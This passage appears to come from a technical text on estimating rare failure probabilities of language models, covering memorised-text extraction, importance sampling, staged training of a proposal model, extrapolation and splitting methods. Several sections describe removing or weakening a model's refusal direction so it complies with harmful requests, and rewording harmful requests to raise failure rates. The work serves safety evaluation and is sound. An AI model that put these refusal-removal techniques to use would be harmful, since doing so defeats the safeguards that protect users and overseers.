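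### One exact copy and its many near-copies

An evaluator can compute the probability of an exact copy without sampling, because it is the path probability of the target and every token on that path is known in advance. A model can process all the positions of an existing text in parallel, so one run over the prompt and target together gives all 50 factors of the path probability, which the evaluator then multiplies.

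Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed measuring copying by this probability because greedy decoding misses much of it. In one of their examples, the correct token at one position is only the second most likely, so greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, departs from the text. Top-k sampling still reproduces the whole target with a probability of 16.2%.

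To measure how close a response is to the known text, Cooper and colleagues mainly use the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. The simpler *Hamming distance* counts the positions at which two sequences differ. If a response has one extra token at the start, every later token is shifted by one position, and the Hamming distance can be as high as 50. The Levenshtein distance is only 2, because one need only delete the extra token at the start and insert the missing one at the end.

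Let s be the target, d(y, s) the distance between a response y and the target, and m the number of changes allowed. The *near-verbatim extraction probability* is

pₘ = Σ P(y | x), summed over all responses y of the target's length with d(y, s) ≤ m.

This is the failure probability p under a judge that marks every response within m changes of the target as a failure. When m = 0, it is the probability of an exact copy. The experiments allow up to five changes, and a passage counts as *extractable* if the probability is at least 0.001.

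The sum has far too many terms to compute one at a time. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a 50-token target, there are 1.6 million sequences within one replacement of the target, 1.25 trillion within two and about 7 × 10²⁸ within five. Insertions and deletions add more. Almost all of these sequences have negligible probability because they put an absurd word in the middle of a familiar sentence, so a search needs to find only the few near-copies the model might plausibly write.

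### Beam search under a decoding rule

*Beam search* moves down the generation tree one level at a time and never holds more than B partial responses, where B is the *beam width*. At each level it does three things:

1. It runs the model on every partial response in the beam to get the next-token probabilities.
2. It extends each partial response with each possible next token and computes the new path probabilities.
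3. It keeps the B most probable extensions and permanently drops the rest.

People normally use beam search to find one highly probable response. Cooper and colleagues adapt it to add up the probabilities of responses under a particular decoding rule, which in their experiments is top-k sampling with k = 40 at temperature 1. In the second step, the program extends each partial response with only the 40 most likely tokens and uses their rescaled probabilities, so every score is the exact probability of a path under the decoding rule. At the last level, the program skips the third step because it has already computed the probabilities of all the extensions. With B = 20, it returns up to 800 complete responses and adds up the probabilities of those within m changes of the target.

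The total is a sound lower bound on pₘ because, as in the search by Nazeri and colleagues, it adds up the probabilities of failing branches that do not overlap. The bound applies to top-40 decoding and may not hold for the untruncated model. Cooper and colleagues use it as their estimate of pₘ but warn that it is an underestimate. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, also describes it as a proxy for the true probability.

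A second version of the program also checks the distance during the search. Under the Hamming distance, a partial response with more than m mismatches can never become a near-copy, so the program drops it. Under the Levenshtein distance, a later insertion or deletion can realign the two texts, so the program compares the partial response with every opening of the target and drops it only if the closest one is more than m changes away. These checks take no forward passes, and they free places in the beam for partial responses that can still become near-copies.

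### A three-token example

Suppose the target is "the old house", with one replacement allowed. The beam width is 2, and top-k decoding leaves two tokens at each step. The first token is "the" with probability 0.6 or "an" with probability 0.4, and the beam keeps both. The second step produces four openings.

| Opening | Path probability | Changes so far | Plain beam search | With the distance check |
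|---|---|---|---|---|
| the old | 0.42 | 0 | kept | kept |
| an empty | 0.24 | 2 | kept | dropped as too distant |
| the big | 0.18 | 1 | dropped | kept |
| an old | 0.16 | 1 | dropped | dropped for lack of room |

After "the old", the model writes "house" with probability 0.8 and "man" with probability 0.2. "House" completes an exact copy with path probability 0.336, and "man" completes a near-copy with path probability 0.084. No continuation of "an empty" can qualify, so plain beam search gives a lower bound of 0.336 + 0.084 = 0.42.

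The distance check gives the second place in the beam to "the big". If "house" follows with probability 0.5, "the big house" adds 0.09 and the bound rises to 0.51. Both versions of the search miss "an old house". If "house" follows "an old" with probability 0.9, this near-copy has a probability of 0.144 and the true total is 0.654, almost twice the probability of an exact copy.

The program can also give an upper bound by adding to the lower bound the probability of every partial response it dropped while a near-copy was still possible. In the example, only "an old" qualifies, so the upper bound is 0.51 + 0.16 = 0.67. Over 50 tokens, the dropped probability usually accumulates until the upper bound is too loose to be useful, and Cooper and colleagues rely on the lower bound.

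The distance check does not always raise the lower bound. A partial response that gains a place in the beam may later push out a better one and then fail to become a near-copy. Cooper and colleagues construct a case where this happens, but in their experiments the bounds with the check were consistently at least as high as those without it.

### Cost and accuracy

The table gives the number of tokens the model processes for a 50-token prompt and a 50-token target, assuming it processes the prompt only once.

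| Method | Tokens processed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One run over the target | 100 | Exact probability of an exact copy |
| Beam search, B = 20 | 1,030 | Lower bound on pₘ |
| 3,000 samples | 147,050 | 95% chance of at least one near-copy if pₘ = 0.001 |
| 100,000 samples | 4,900,050 | Relative error of 10% if pₘ = 0.001 |

Beam search processes about one 4,800th as many tokens as the largest sampling run, but its lower bound may fall short of pₘ by an unknown amount, whereas the sampling estimate has a known relative error. The difference in tokens is much smaller for passages that the model has memorised well. For one famous sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produces an exact copy with probability 0.143, and beam search gives a lower bound of 0.716 on the probability of a near-copy. With a probability that high, about 40 samples would give a relative error of 10% while processing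 about twice as many tokens as the search.

Cooper and colleagues compared the bound with sampling on only one passage, the *Great Gatsby* passage whose estimate took thousands of samples to settle. The bound was about 0.01, which is 89.4% of the average estimate from three runs of 10,000 samples each. Those runs would contain only about 330 near-copies in total, so with sampling error alone, the bound could be anywhere from roughly 80% to 100% of the true probability.

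Exact copies allow a broader check, because one run of the model over the target gives their true probability. On Wikipedia articles, plain beam search found between 80% and 88% as many extractable exact copies as the direct calculation, depending on model size. Beam search with the distance check found 97% as many on *The Great Gatsby* with Llama 2 70B. Some of the differences come from rounding, which makes the model's probabilities vary slightly between the two ways of running it.

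A wider beam made little difference. For *Winnie-the-Pooh* and Llama 2 70B, raising B from 20 to 40 increased the number of extractable passages from 962 to 988 and nearly doubled the running time. This suggests that the narrower beam missed few of the more probable near-copies. Many improbable near-copies could still add up to a large total probability, but a beam of 40 would miss those too.

### How much exact matching misses

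The experiments covered Wikipedia articles with OLMo 2, emails from the Enron archive with Pythia, and public-domain books with Llama. All the texts were in the models' training data. In the table, the first column of results shows how often greedy decoding gives an exact copy. The other two show the share of passages that the model has at least a 0.001 probability of reproducing, first exactly and then with up to five changes.

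| Model and text | Greedy, exact | Exact copy | Up to five changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B, Wikipedia | 0.33% | 1.02% | 1.88% |
| OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia | 0.61% | 1.61% | 2.57% |
| Pythia 12B, Enron emails | 3.84% | 6.52% | 7.80% |
| Llama 2 7B, *The Great Gatsby* | 0.47% | 1.21% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 13B, *The Great Gatsby* | 0.79% | 2.46% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, *The Great Gatsby* | 7.24% | 20.91% | 32.3% |

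The last column comes from beam search, so the true shares may be higher. For Llama 2 70B, Cooper and colleagues count 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* that are extractable only if near-copies are included. They also used beam search to identify exact copies, and it missed 86 extractable ones that the direct calculation finds, so the true number could be as low as 1,520. The passages also overlap heavily because a new one starts every 20 characters, so one memorised paragraph can account for many of them.

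Many of these passages are far above the threshold. Their near-copy probability averages 0.086 and is highest, at 0.863, for a passage with a typing error in the training copy of the book, where "when" is missing its last letter. The search found no exact copy of that passage because the model tends to correct the error. Most other differences involve spacing, punctuation or spelling.

No fixed correction could convert the probability of an exact copy into that of a near-copy, because the share of near-copy probability that comes from exact copies varies with the model and the text. For the median extractable passage in the Enron emails, that share is 4.7% in the smallest Pythia model and 61.9% in the largest. For Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*, the share falls as the models grow.

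Texts from outside the training data served as a control. None of 10,457 passages from a book published in 2025 reached the threshold on any Llama 2 model. Five passages from newer Wikipedia pages reached it on OLMo 2, but all five contained standard wording or other text that had been online before the model's training data cutoff.

### Why a known target helps

Because the target text is known, the distance check can prove that a branch contains no near-copies. A harm score from activations or a language model can only suggest that a branch is unpromising. The check also settles harmless branches early, while a list of forbidden terms can do this only for failing branches.

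Memorised text also suits beam search because the model gives most of its tokens a high probability. For a 50-token response to have a probability of 0.001, its tokens must have an average (geometric mean) probability of 0.87. At most nine of them can have a probability of 0.5 or less, so at least 41 must be the model's most likely token at that point. Such a path usually stays near the top of the ranking at every level.

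A path is certain to survive only if it is much more probable. If its probability stays above 1/(B + 1) at every level, the beam cannot drop it, because that would require B other paths at least as probable, and the probabilities would then sum to more than 1. For B = 20 the threshold is about 0.048, and Cooper and colleagues note that most extractable passages have no single continuation that probable.

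Harmful answers from a model that usually refuses have neither advantage. Their wording varies widely, and the most probable openings are usually refusals, which can fill a beam of 20 by themselves. If a harmful answer starts with a token as improbable as C in the toy tree, beam search may permanently drop it at the first step.

An evaluator could still use a harmful text as the target, but adding up its near-copies would be less reliable than for memorised text. With five changes allowed, a refusal that shares no tokens with the target passes the distance check for its first five tokens, and by then it may have pushed the harmful opening out of the beam. The total would also leave out every answer that gives the same information in substantially different words.

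## Sampling from a less safe version of the model

A search is poorly suited to finding a harmful answer that the model can word in millions of ways, because each wording is too improbable to find. Plain sampling can handle this variety, but it almost never reaches the harmful branches. *Importance sampling* also draws responses at random, but from a substitute model, the *proposal*, which fails much more often. It multiplies each failure by a correction factor so that the estimate still equals the target model's p on average.

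### Weighting each failure

Let Q(y | x) be the probability of response y under the proposal. The *importance weight* of y is

w(y) = P(y | x) / Q(y | x).

The evaluator draws N responses from the proposal and computes

p̂ = (w(y₁)J(y₁) + w(y₂)J(y₂) + … + w(y_N)J(y_N)) / N.

If the proposal gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the target does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

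The estimate is unbiased because Q cancels. The mean of a single term is

Σ Q(y | x) × [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)] × J(y) = Σ P(y | x) × J(y) = p.

The cancellation works only for responses that the proposal can produce, so Q must be above zero for every failing response that the target can produce. This is the *support condition*. If the proposal cannot produce some of those failures, the estimate falls below p on average by their total probability under the target. A top-k or top-p filter on the proposal can break the condition by removing tokens that the target still allows.

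The weight of a response is the product of the ratios P/Q at each token. The evaluator already has the proposal's probabilities from sampling and can get the target's by running it once over the finished text. The judge needs to score only complete responses, so the method also works when later text can undo a failure. But small differences between the models multiply. If the target's probability is 1.05 times the proposal's at each of 200 tokens, the weight is about 17,000.

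### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal is the target model restricted to its failures:

Q*(y | x) = P(y | x) × J(y) / p.

Every response from the ideal less safe model is a failure with a weight of exactly p, the failure probability being estimated, so a single sample gives the exact answer. Nobody can build this model directly, because its formula contains p, which is unknown. Sampling from it token by token would also require knowing the chance of eventual failure after every partial response.

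A practical proposal has to come close to Q* in two respects. It should fail often, and it should make all failing responses more probable by about the same factor. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two in a formula for the relative error:

(relative error)² = [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r] / N.

Here r is the share of the proposal's responses that fail, and χ² measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different failures. If it raises them all by the same factor, χ² is zero. For plain sampling, r = p and χ² = 0, so the formula reduces to the one for plain Monte Carlo.

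### An estimate that looks stable and is wrong

Suppose a proposal for the toy tree picks A, B or C as the first token with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, then draws the second token as the target would. About 48% of its responses fail, compared with one in 10,000 for the target.

| First token | Target | Proposal | Weight | Expected failures in 500 samples | Amount each failure adds to the estimate |
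|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.2 | 4.95 | 0.001 | 9.9 × 10⁻³ |
| B | 0.0099 | 0.2 | 0.0495 | 0.1 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.6 | 0.000167 | 240 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

Despite all these failures, the variance falls only by about half, from 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.95 × 10⁻⁵ per sample. Reducing the relative error to 10% still takes about 500,000 samples. In the formula above, the scarcity of failures contributes 1.08 and the uneven amplification contributes 4,969. The proposal makes failures under C 6,000 times as common but failures under A a fifth as common.

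About 90% of 500-sample runs contain failures only under C. Their estimates are roughly 8 × 10⁻⁵, which is C's share of p. The standard error computed from such a run is less than 5% of the estimate, so the textbook 95% interval runs from about 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ and excludes the true value of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵. The actual relative error of a 500-sample run is 315%.

In nearly all the other runs, a failure under B raises the estimate to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ or more. In about one run in a thousand, a failure under A raises it to 0.01, which is a hundred times too high. The method is unbiased only because these rare overestimates balance the usual underestimate. Repeating the run a few times would not reveal the problem, since most runs would give similar estimates.

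A more extreme proposal, which picks A and B only one time in a thousand each, lowers the apparent relative error to about 2% but raises the variance to about 100 times that of plain sampling. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. For a language model, a length cap and the support condition keep the variance finite, but it can still be enormous.

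The error here is only 20% because C accounts for 80% of p. If the missed failures accounted for 99% of p, the usual estimate would be a hundred times too low and would look just as precise.

To fix the problem, the proposal has to make failures common after A and B as well. If the second token produces a failure half the time after every first token, about 134 samples give a relative error of 10%. Changing only the first-token probabilities helps far less, since even the best choice (0.886, 0.089 and 0.025) reduces the variance only by a factor of eight.

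A standard rule for the number of samples does not always reveal this problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that in a fairly general setting, accurate estimation takes about exp(D) samples. For a rare failure, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q* and the proposal Q, defined as the average of ln(Q*(y)/Q(y)) over responses drawn from Q*. On the toy tree, the rule gives 1/p, or about 10,000 samples, for plain sampling, but only about eight for the proposal above.

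The full theorem, as restated in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026), has a looser error bound because it includes a term for failures whose weights are far above the typical weight. In the toy tree, these are the failures under A and B, which make up a fifth of p. With 500 samples, the theorem guarantees only that the average error is at most 125% of p.

### A steered model as the proposal

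Angell and colleagues construct the proposal by weakening the target's tendency to refuse. They compute a *refusal direction* as a difference in means, like the harmful direction that guides a search, but from prompts instead of responses. They compute candidate directions at many layers and positions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They then choose the one whose removal makes the model comply with harmful requests while hardly changing its output on harmless ones.

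During generation, they subtract part of this direction from the residual stream h at every layer:

h → h − λ(r · h)r,

where r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and λ is between 0 and 1. Changing a model's activations in this way is called *steering*. At λ = 1 the direction disappears completely. A higher λ produces more harmful answers but also moves the proposal further from the target, so the best setting is often below 1.

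Two further adjustments bring the proposal closer to the target:

- In *mixing*, the proposal's next-token probabilities are a weighted average of the steered model's and the target's, with a share α for the target.
- In *switching*, the steered model writes the first few tokens and the target writes the rest.

Mixing ensures that the proposal can produce everything the target can. It also limits the weights, as *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) pointed out for mixtures that include the target. If the evaluator picks one of the two models at random for each whole response, with probability α of picking the target, no weight can exceed 1/α. Mixing at each token gives a much weaker limit, because the factor of 1/α applies to every token. With α = 0.5 and 20 tokens, a weight can reach about a million.

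Switching reduces the number of factors, since the ratio is 1 at every token after the switch. But it doesn't make failures more common from then on. The toy proposal, for example, switches after one token, so failures after A are as rare as they are in the target.

Angell and colleagues choose λ, α and the switching point with the *cross-entropy method*, which looks for the available proposal closest to Q*. They first draw pilot samples using randomly chosen settings. For each candidate setting φ, they then compute

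L(φ) = −(1/k) Σ w(yᵢ) × J(yᵢ) × ln Q_φ(yᵢ | x),

where k is the number of pilot samples and w corrects for how they were drawn. The setting with the lowest L gives the highest probability to the failures found so far, with more emphasis on those that are more likely under the target. The pilot covers 10% of the requests, and the chosen setting then serves for all of them.

On each target model, the chosen proposal had a lower mean squared error than the other steering strengths tested. But only failures in the pilot samples affect L, so if the pilot misses a whole kind of failure, the method won't account for that kind when choosing a proposal.

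### How well the estimates agree with plain sampling

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the requests and models from their repeated-sampling experiment. For most requests, 1,000 weighted samples gave an estimate close to the one from 10,000 plain samples. Across their benchmarks, importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report estimating probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ with 500 samples.

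They also tested two faults that can appear in answers to innocuous questions: *sycophancy* (excessive agreement with the user) and *hallucination* (invented facts). For each fault, they put 20 leading questions to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and steered each model towards the fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. The gain was larger for sycophancy, the rarer fault.

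The comparison provides little evidence about probabilities below 10⁻⁴ because it leaves out every request that produced no failures in 10,000 plain samples. The smallest reference value is therefore one failure in 10,000, and an estimate based on a single failure is very uncertain.

The method did worse in an outside test by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026). In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, they ran it on Llama-3.1-8B as a baseline for their own method, with 1,024 samples and five repetitions. For disinformation, the average estimate was 1.8 × 10⁻², 31% below the reference value from 10,000 plain samples. A single run of 1,024 plain samples would have a relative error of about 19% for this category. For illegal goods, the average estimate was 5.7 × 10⁻³, more than twice the reference value.

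The result of this test may reflect the tuning more than the method. For disinformation, only 2.3% of the proposal's responses were failures, slightly less than the target's rate of 2.6%, so the proposal in this test was hardly less safe than the target.

Liu and colleagues also found the toy tree's problem in a real model. They tuned a proposal to produce very toxic stories from a small story-writing model, and the estimate from its samples was 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, within 4% of the reference. They then lowered the toxicity score needed to count as a failure and reused the samples. The new estimate was 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, less than half the reference of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, because the proposal rarely wrote the milder stories that now counted as failures.

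### From one request to many

When each estimate takes less compute, researchers can study many wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to trick the target model. For a request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated p rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28 under the most harmful rewording. For a request about demeaning someone because of their gender, Phi-4's rose from 5.0 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³.

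Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the increase, but plain sampling confirmed a real increase. In a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 samples to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst rewordings. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%.

The very low estimates are harder to trust. A value of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² from several hundred weighted samples means any failures in the sample had tiny weights. The target may be that safe on the original wording, or it may have more likely failures that the proposal rarely produces, as with A and B in the toy tree. Plain sampling would need an unrealistic number of samples to tell which is true.

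Because p varies so much between wordings, a developer would want to know how high it might be for requests that nobody has tested. Suppose n future requests come independently from some population, and let F(τ) be the share of that population with a failure probability of at most τ. The chance that at least one of the n requests has a higher failure probability is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of requests have p above 0.1, a batch of 100 requests has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. According to *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the largest value in a big sample tends to follow one of three families of distributions. Analysts can fit one of these to predict values higher than any they have observed.

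Angell and colleagues estimate F directly from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, without fitting any of these families, and use the formula to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. The random split seems to put rewordings of the same request in both groups, so the requests in the second group closely resembled those used for prediction. Without a fitted family, the method also assigns zero probability to any p higher than the highest in the first group.

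The method needs access to the model's weights for steering. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with models that answer without a chain of thought. They show how to include the chain in the importance weight, but a chain of thousands of tokens would multiply that weight by thousands more factors.

### Training the proposal in stages

Steering changes a model in only a few ways, and Angell and colleagues need failures in the pilot samples to choose among the settings. When p is 10⁻⁸, even a moderately unsafe proposal may produce no failures. Yang and colleagues instead train the proposal, starting from a copy of the target. Their method, *Iterative Unalignment*, uses a *surrogate*, a score that measures how close the model is to failing even when no response has failed.

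In the simplest task, a failure is any response that contains a particular token. The surrogate is the average log-probability that the proposal gives that token at each step. This log-probability is available even when the proposal doesn't sample the token, so training can raise the failure rate before any failure has been sampled.

Training repeats four steps 300 times:

1. Draw 128 responses from the current proposal.
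2. Compute the surrogate for each response, and a penalty for how far the proposal's next-token probabilities have moved from the target's.
3. Adjust the proposal's weights to raise the surrogate minus λ times the penalty. (This λ has nothing to do with the steering strength.)
4. Raise λ if the importance weights in the batch are too uneven, and lower it if they are more even than necessary.

The fourth step has two stages. While fewer than 10% of the responses fail, it uses the weights of the whole batch and allows large differences between them. Once failures are more common, it uses only the weights of the failing responses and keeps them more even. If the penalty is too weak, the proposal converges on a few easy ways to fail and the estimate comes out too low, while too strong a penalty makes the proposal rarely fail.

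After training, the program freezes the proposal, draws new responses and applies the usual weighted average. The estimate is unbiased regardless of how well the training went, as long as the proposal can still produce every failure. But the program can detect uneven weights only among failures it has sampled. If an update makes some kind of failure less likely, the next batch is less likely to include it, so its large weights can go unnoticed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their check on the weights can't rule this out.

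### Checking probabilities of one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested 319 conditions on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Of these, 246 required a single token to appear in a response of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Ten required three tokens, either in a fixed order or in any order, and 63 required a simple profanity classifier to score the response above a threshold. The rarest condition had a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹.

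Plain sampling would need about 10¹¹ responses to measure a probability of 10⁻⁹ with a relative error of 10%. For single tokens, there is a shortcut. Let v be the token in question. For each ordinary response from the target, the evaluator computes

Σ P(v | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁), summed over every position i before which v has not appeared.

This sum replaces the random event "v appears for the first time here" with its probability, so the sum's average over responses is exactly p. Every response contributes a positive number even if v never appears, and the same responses can be used to estimate p for every token in the vocabulary. With 1,024,000 responses, the estimated relative error was 0.74% for the rarest token in GPT-2's 50-token responses and 1.32% for the rarest in Gemma-2.

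These reference values could still leave out a rare branch. If the model enters some branch once in 100 million responses and then produces v half the time, the branch alone adds 5 × 10⁻⁹ to p. A sample of a million responses would contain no response from that branch 99% of the time. Close agreement between the reference value and the estimate from the trained proposal is good evidence that both are right, unless both leave out the same branch.

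Yang and colleagues measured accuracy by how close 95% of repeated runs came to the reference. For the 60 GPT-2 conditions with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷, 128 responses from the trained proposal typically gave an estimate within a factor of about 15 of the reference. The table shows how many responses it took to get within a factor of ten in 95% of runs. The last column includes the compute used for training, and a value below 1 means that plain sampling took less compute.

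| Condition on GPT-2 Small | p | Plain samples | Samples after training | Plain compute ÷ total compute with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tokens in order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| Three tokens in order | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| Three tokens in order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
| One token in 50 (average of ten) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 |

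For single tokens on GPT-2, training a proposal takes as much compute as sampling about 46,000 plain responses, so it saves compute only when p is very small. When p is around 10⁻⁴, where Angell and colleagues could check their results, plain sampling usually takes less compute than training a new proposal for one prompt if an estimate within a factor of ten is enough. A steered proposal avoids most of the training compute because the same setting can be used for many prompts.

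The gains were smaller on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2, and smaller when the three tokens could appear in any order, since the proposal then had to cover six orders instead of one. Harmful answers are more varied still, and there is no obvious surrogate for them. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary condition for the failure. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the surrogate could be the probability of the delete command. In a preliminary test with tokens, the error grew as the surrogate matched the failure less closely. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested the method on harmful answers or compared it directly with the steered proposals.

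### Extrapolating from a mixture of two models

A less safe model can also be used without importance weights. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri measure the failure rates of a series of models between a less safe version and the target, then extrapolate the trend to the target. Their target was Qwen 3 4B, and the less safe version was the same model with its refusal direction removed.

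The models in between combine the two sets of scores from which the next-token probabilities come:

z(α) = α × z_target + (1 − α) × z_unsafe.

At α = 0 the combination is the less safe model, and at α = 1 it is the target. An earlier technique from the AI company Goodfire uses the same kind of combination, but with α outside the range from 0 to 1. It made some rare harmful responses 10 to 300 times more common, but its purpose was to find them rather than to estimate their probability.

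The program starts near the target and lowers α in steps of 0.05, drawing ten responses at each step, until at least half are harmful. It then raises α back towards the target, drawing up to 100 responses at each step, and stops when none are harmful. Finally, it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate and extends it to estimate the rate at the target, α = 1. For example, if the rate falls from 50% at α = 0.4 to 5% at α = 0.6, the estimate is 0.05%.

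Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the failure rate was roughly linear in α when the rate was below 50%. They warn that this empirical pattern may not hold elsewhere, and the method does not correct the estimate when the pattern fails. On the toy tree, with the earlier proposal as the less safe model, the failure rate is 48% at α = 0 and 1.3% at α = 0.5. A line through the logarithms of those rates gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ at α = 1, more than three times the true p. Drawing more responses at the same two values of α would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error. Importance sampling, by contrast, converges to the true p as the number of samples grows, if the support condition holds.

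The reported thirtyfold saving comes from a test of how well the method ranks prompts. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts that gave no harmful answers in 100 samples and split them into those that gave at least one in 100,000 samples and those that gave none. They then measured how often a method gave a higher estimate to a prompt from the first group than to one from the second. Their method ranked the prompts as well as plain sampling that used up to 30 times as many responses. A method that overestimated every probability tenfold would get the same score, so the result does not show how accurate the estimates are.

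The extrapolation also ranked prompts better than importance sampling did. However, the importance-sampling baseline drew whole responses from the model with its refusal direction removed. It did not use the mixing, switching or choice of steering strength that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights, so the comparison does not show whether extrapolation would beat their full method.

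## Multiplying partial responses that move towards failure

Importance sampling finds rare failures by changing the model, whereas *splitting* keeps the model the same and changes how often it continues each partial response. The program keeps a population of partial responses, copies the ones that have moved closer to failure and lets the model continue each copy separately. A failure that is very unlikely to occur in one attempt may then be reached in several smaller steps.

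### A small probability as a product of larger ones

Let A₁, A₂, …, A_K be events, each contained in the one before, with A_K the failure itself. For toxic text, they could be scores above 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to the score that counts as a failure. Then

p = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(A_K | A_{K−1}).

The program starts n responses and records the share that reaches the first level. It discards the rest, copies the ones that reached it until there are n again, and continues each copy from the point where its original reached the level. It repeats this for each later level, and the estimate of p is the product of the shares at all the levels. Structural engineers know one form of the method as subset simulation, after Au and Beck's *Estimation of small failure probabilities in high dimensions by subset simulation* (2001).

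Suppose the failure probability p is 10⁻⁸ and there are four levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.01. In the ideal case where all draws are independent, n draws at each level estimate its conditional probability with a squared relative error of 0.99/(0.01n), or 99/n. The squared relative error of the product of the four estimates is about 396/n. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 39,600 draws per level, or about 160,000 in total. Plain sampling would need about 10¹⁰ draws for the same error, and 160,000 of them would contain 0.0016 failures on average.

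Adding levels reduces the total number of draws up to a point. Eight levels of 0.1 need about 58,000 draws, and the total reaches its minimum of about 52,000 at around 11 or 12 levels.

In practice, the draws are not independent, because copies share an opening. In the example, about 396 responses survive the first level, and each gets about 100 copies. If only four of those survivors had openings that could lead to failure, the estimate would depend on how many such openings were sampled, and the relative error would be at least 50%. The levels therefore have to track the chance of eventual failure. A score that measures only how bad the text looks so far can multiply openings that don't lead to failure.

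The method also needs neighbouring levels to be close together. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) treats splitting as a special case of moving samples through a chain of distributions, and the resulting estimates are accurate only if each distribution overlaps enough with the next.

### The ideal guide already contains the answer

As in a search, the best possible guide is h(y), the chance of eventual failure after the partial response y. In the toy tree, it is 0.00001 at A, 0.001 at B and 0.8 at C. At any node, it is the average of its values at the children, weighted by their next-token probabilities:

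h(y) = Σ P(t | x, y) × h(yt), summed over all next tokens t.

With this guide, a program could sample failures directly. It would choose each token with probability

q(t | y) = P(t | x, y) × h(yt) / h(y).

Multiplying these factors along a path cancels every h except the first and the last. The first is p, the value at the root, and the last is J(y), the judge's verdict on the complete response. The result is P(y | x) × J(y) / p, which is the ideal proposal for importance sampling. In the toy tree, the program would start 9.9% of its samples with A, 9.9% with B and 80.2% with C, which are their shares of p, and every sample would fail.

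At the root, the model has not written anything yet, so h equals p. If we knew the ideal guide, we would therefore not need to sample. Practical methods use an approximation, and they must stay correct even when the approximation is poor.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

The main method of this kind for language models comes from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024). *Sequential Monte Carlo* is the general name for methods that extend, weight and copy a population of samples. Others had already applied it to language models, using guides based on only the next few tokens. Zhao and colleagues instead train a guide, which they call a *twist function* and write as ψ, to predict a property of the finished response. The ideal ψ equals h up to a constant factor.

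The program keeps N partial responses and repeats three steps for each token:

1. It extends every partial response y by one token t, drawn from a proposal q.
2. It gives the extended response the weight w = [P(t | x, y) / q(t | y)] × [ψ(yt) / ψ(y)]. At the root ψ is 1, and at the last token the judge's verdict replaces ψ(yt).
3. It draws N partial responses from the population, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Promising ones are likely to get several copies, and poor ones tend to disappear.

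The estimate of p is the product of the average weights at each token position. It is unbiased for any guide ψ, provided that neither the guide nor the proposal rules out a possible failure. The values of ψ cancel along any path, so the choice of guide affects only how much the estimate varies.

The simplest proposal is the target model itself, but copying can only duplicate partial responses that have already been drawn. With 1,000 partial responses on the toy tree, about 90% of runs never draw C as the first token. Even with the ideal guide, the estimates from those runs average only a fifth of p.

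Zhao and colleagues therefore also use the guide to choose tokens, with q proportional to P(t | x, y) × ψ(yt). They design the guide so that one pass scores every token in the vocabulary. With the ideal guide, the average weight would be p at the first token and 1 at every later one, so a single response would give p exactly.

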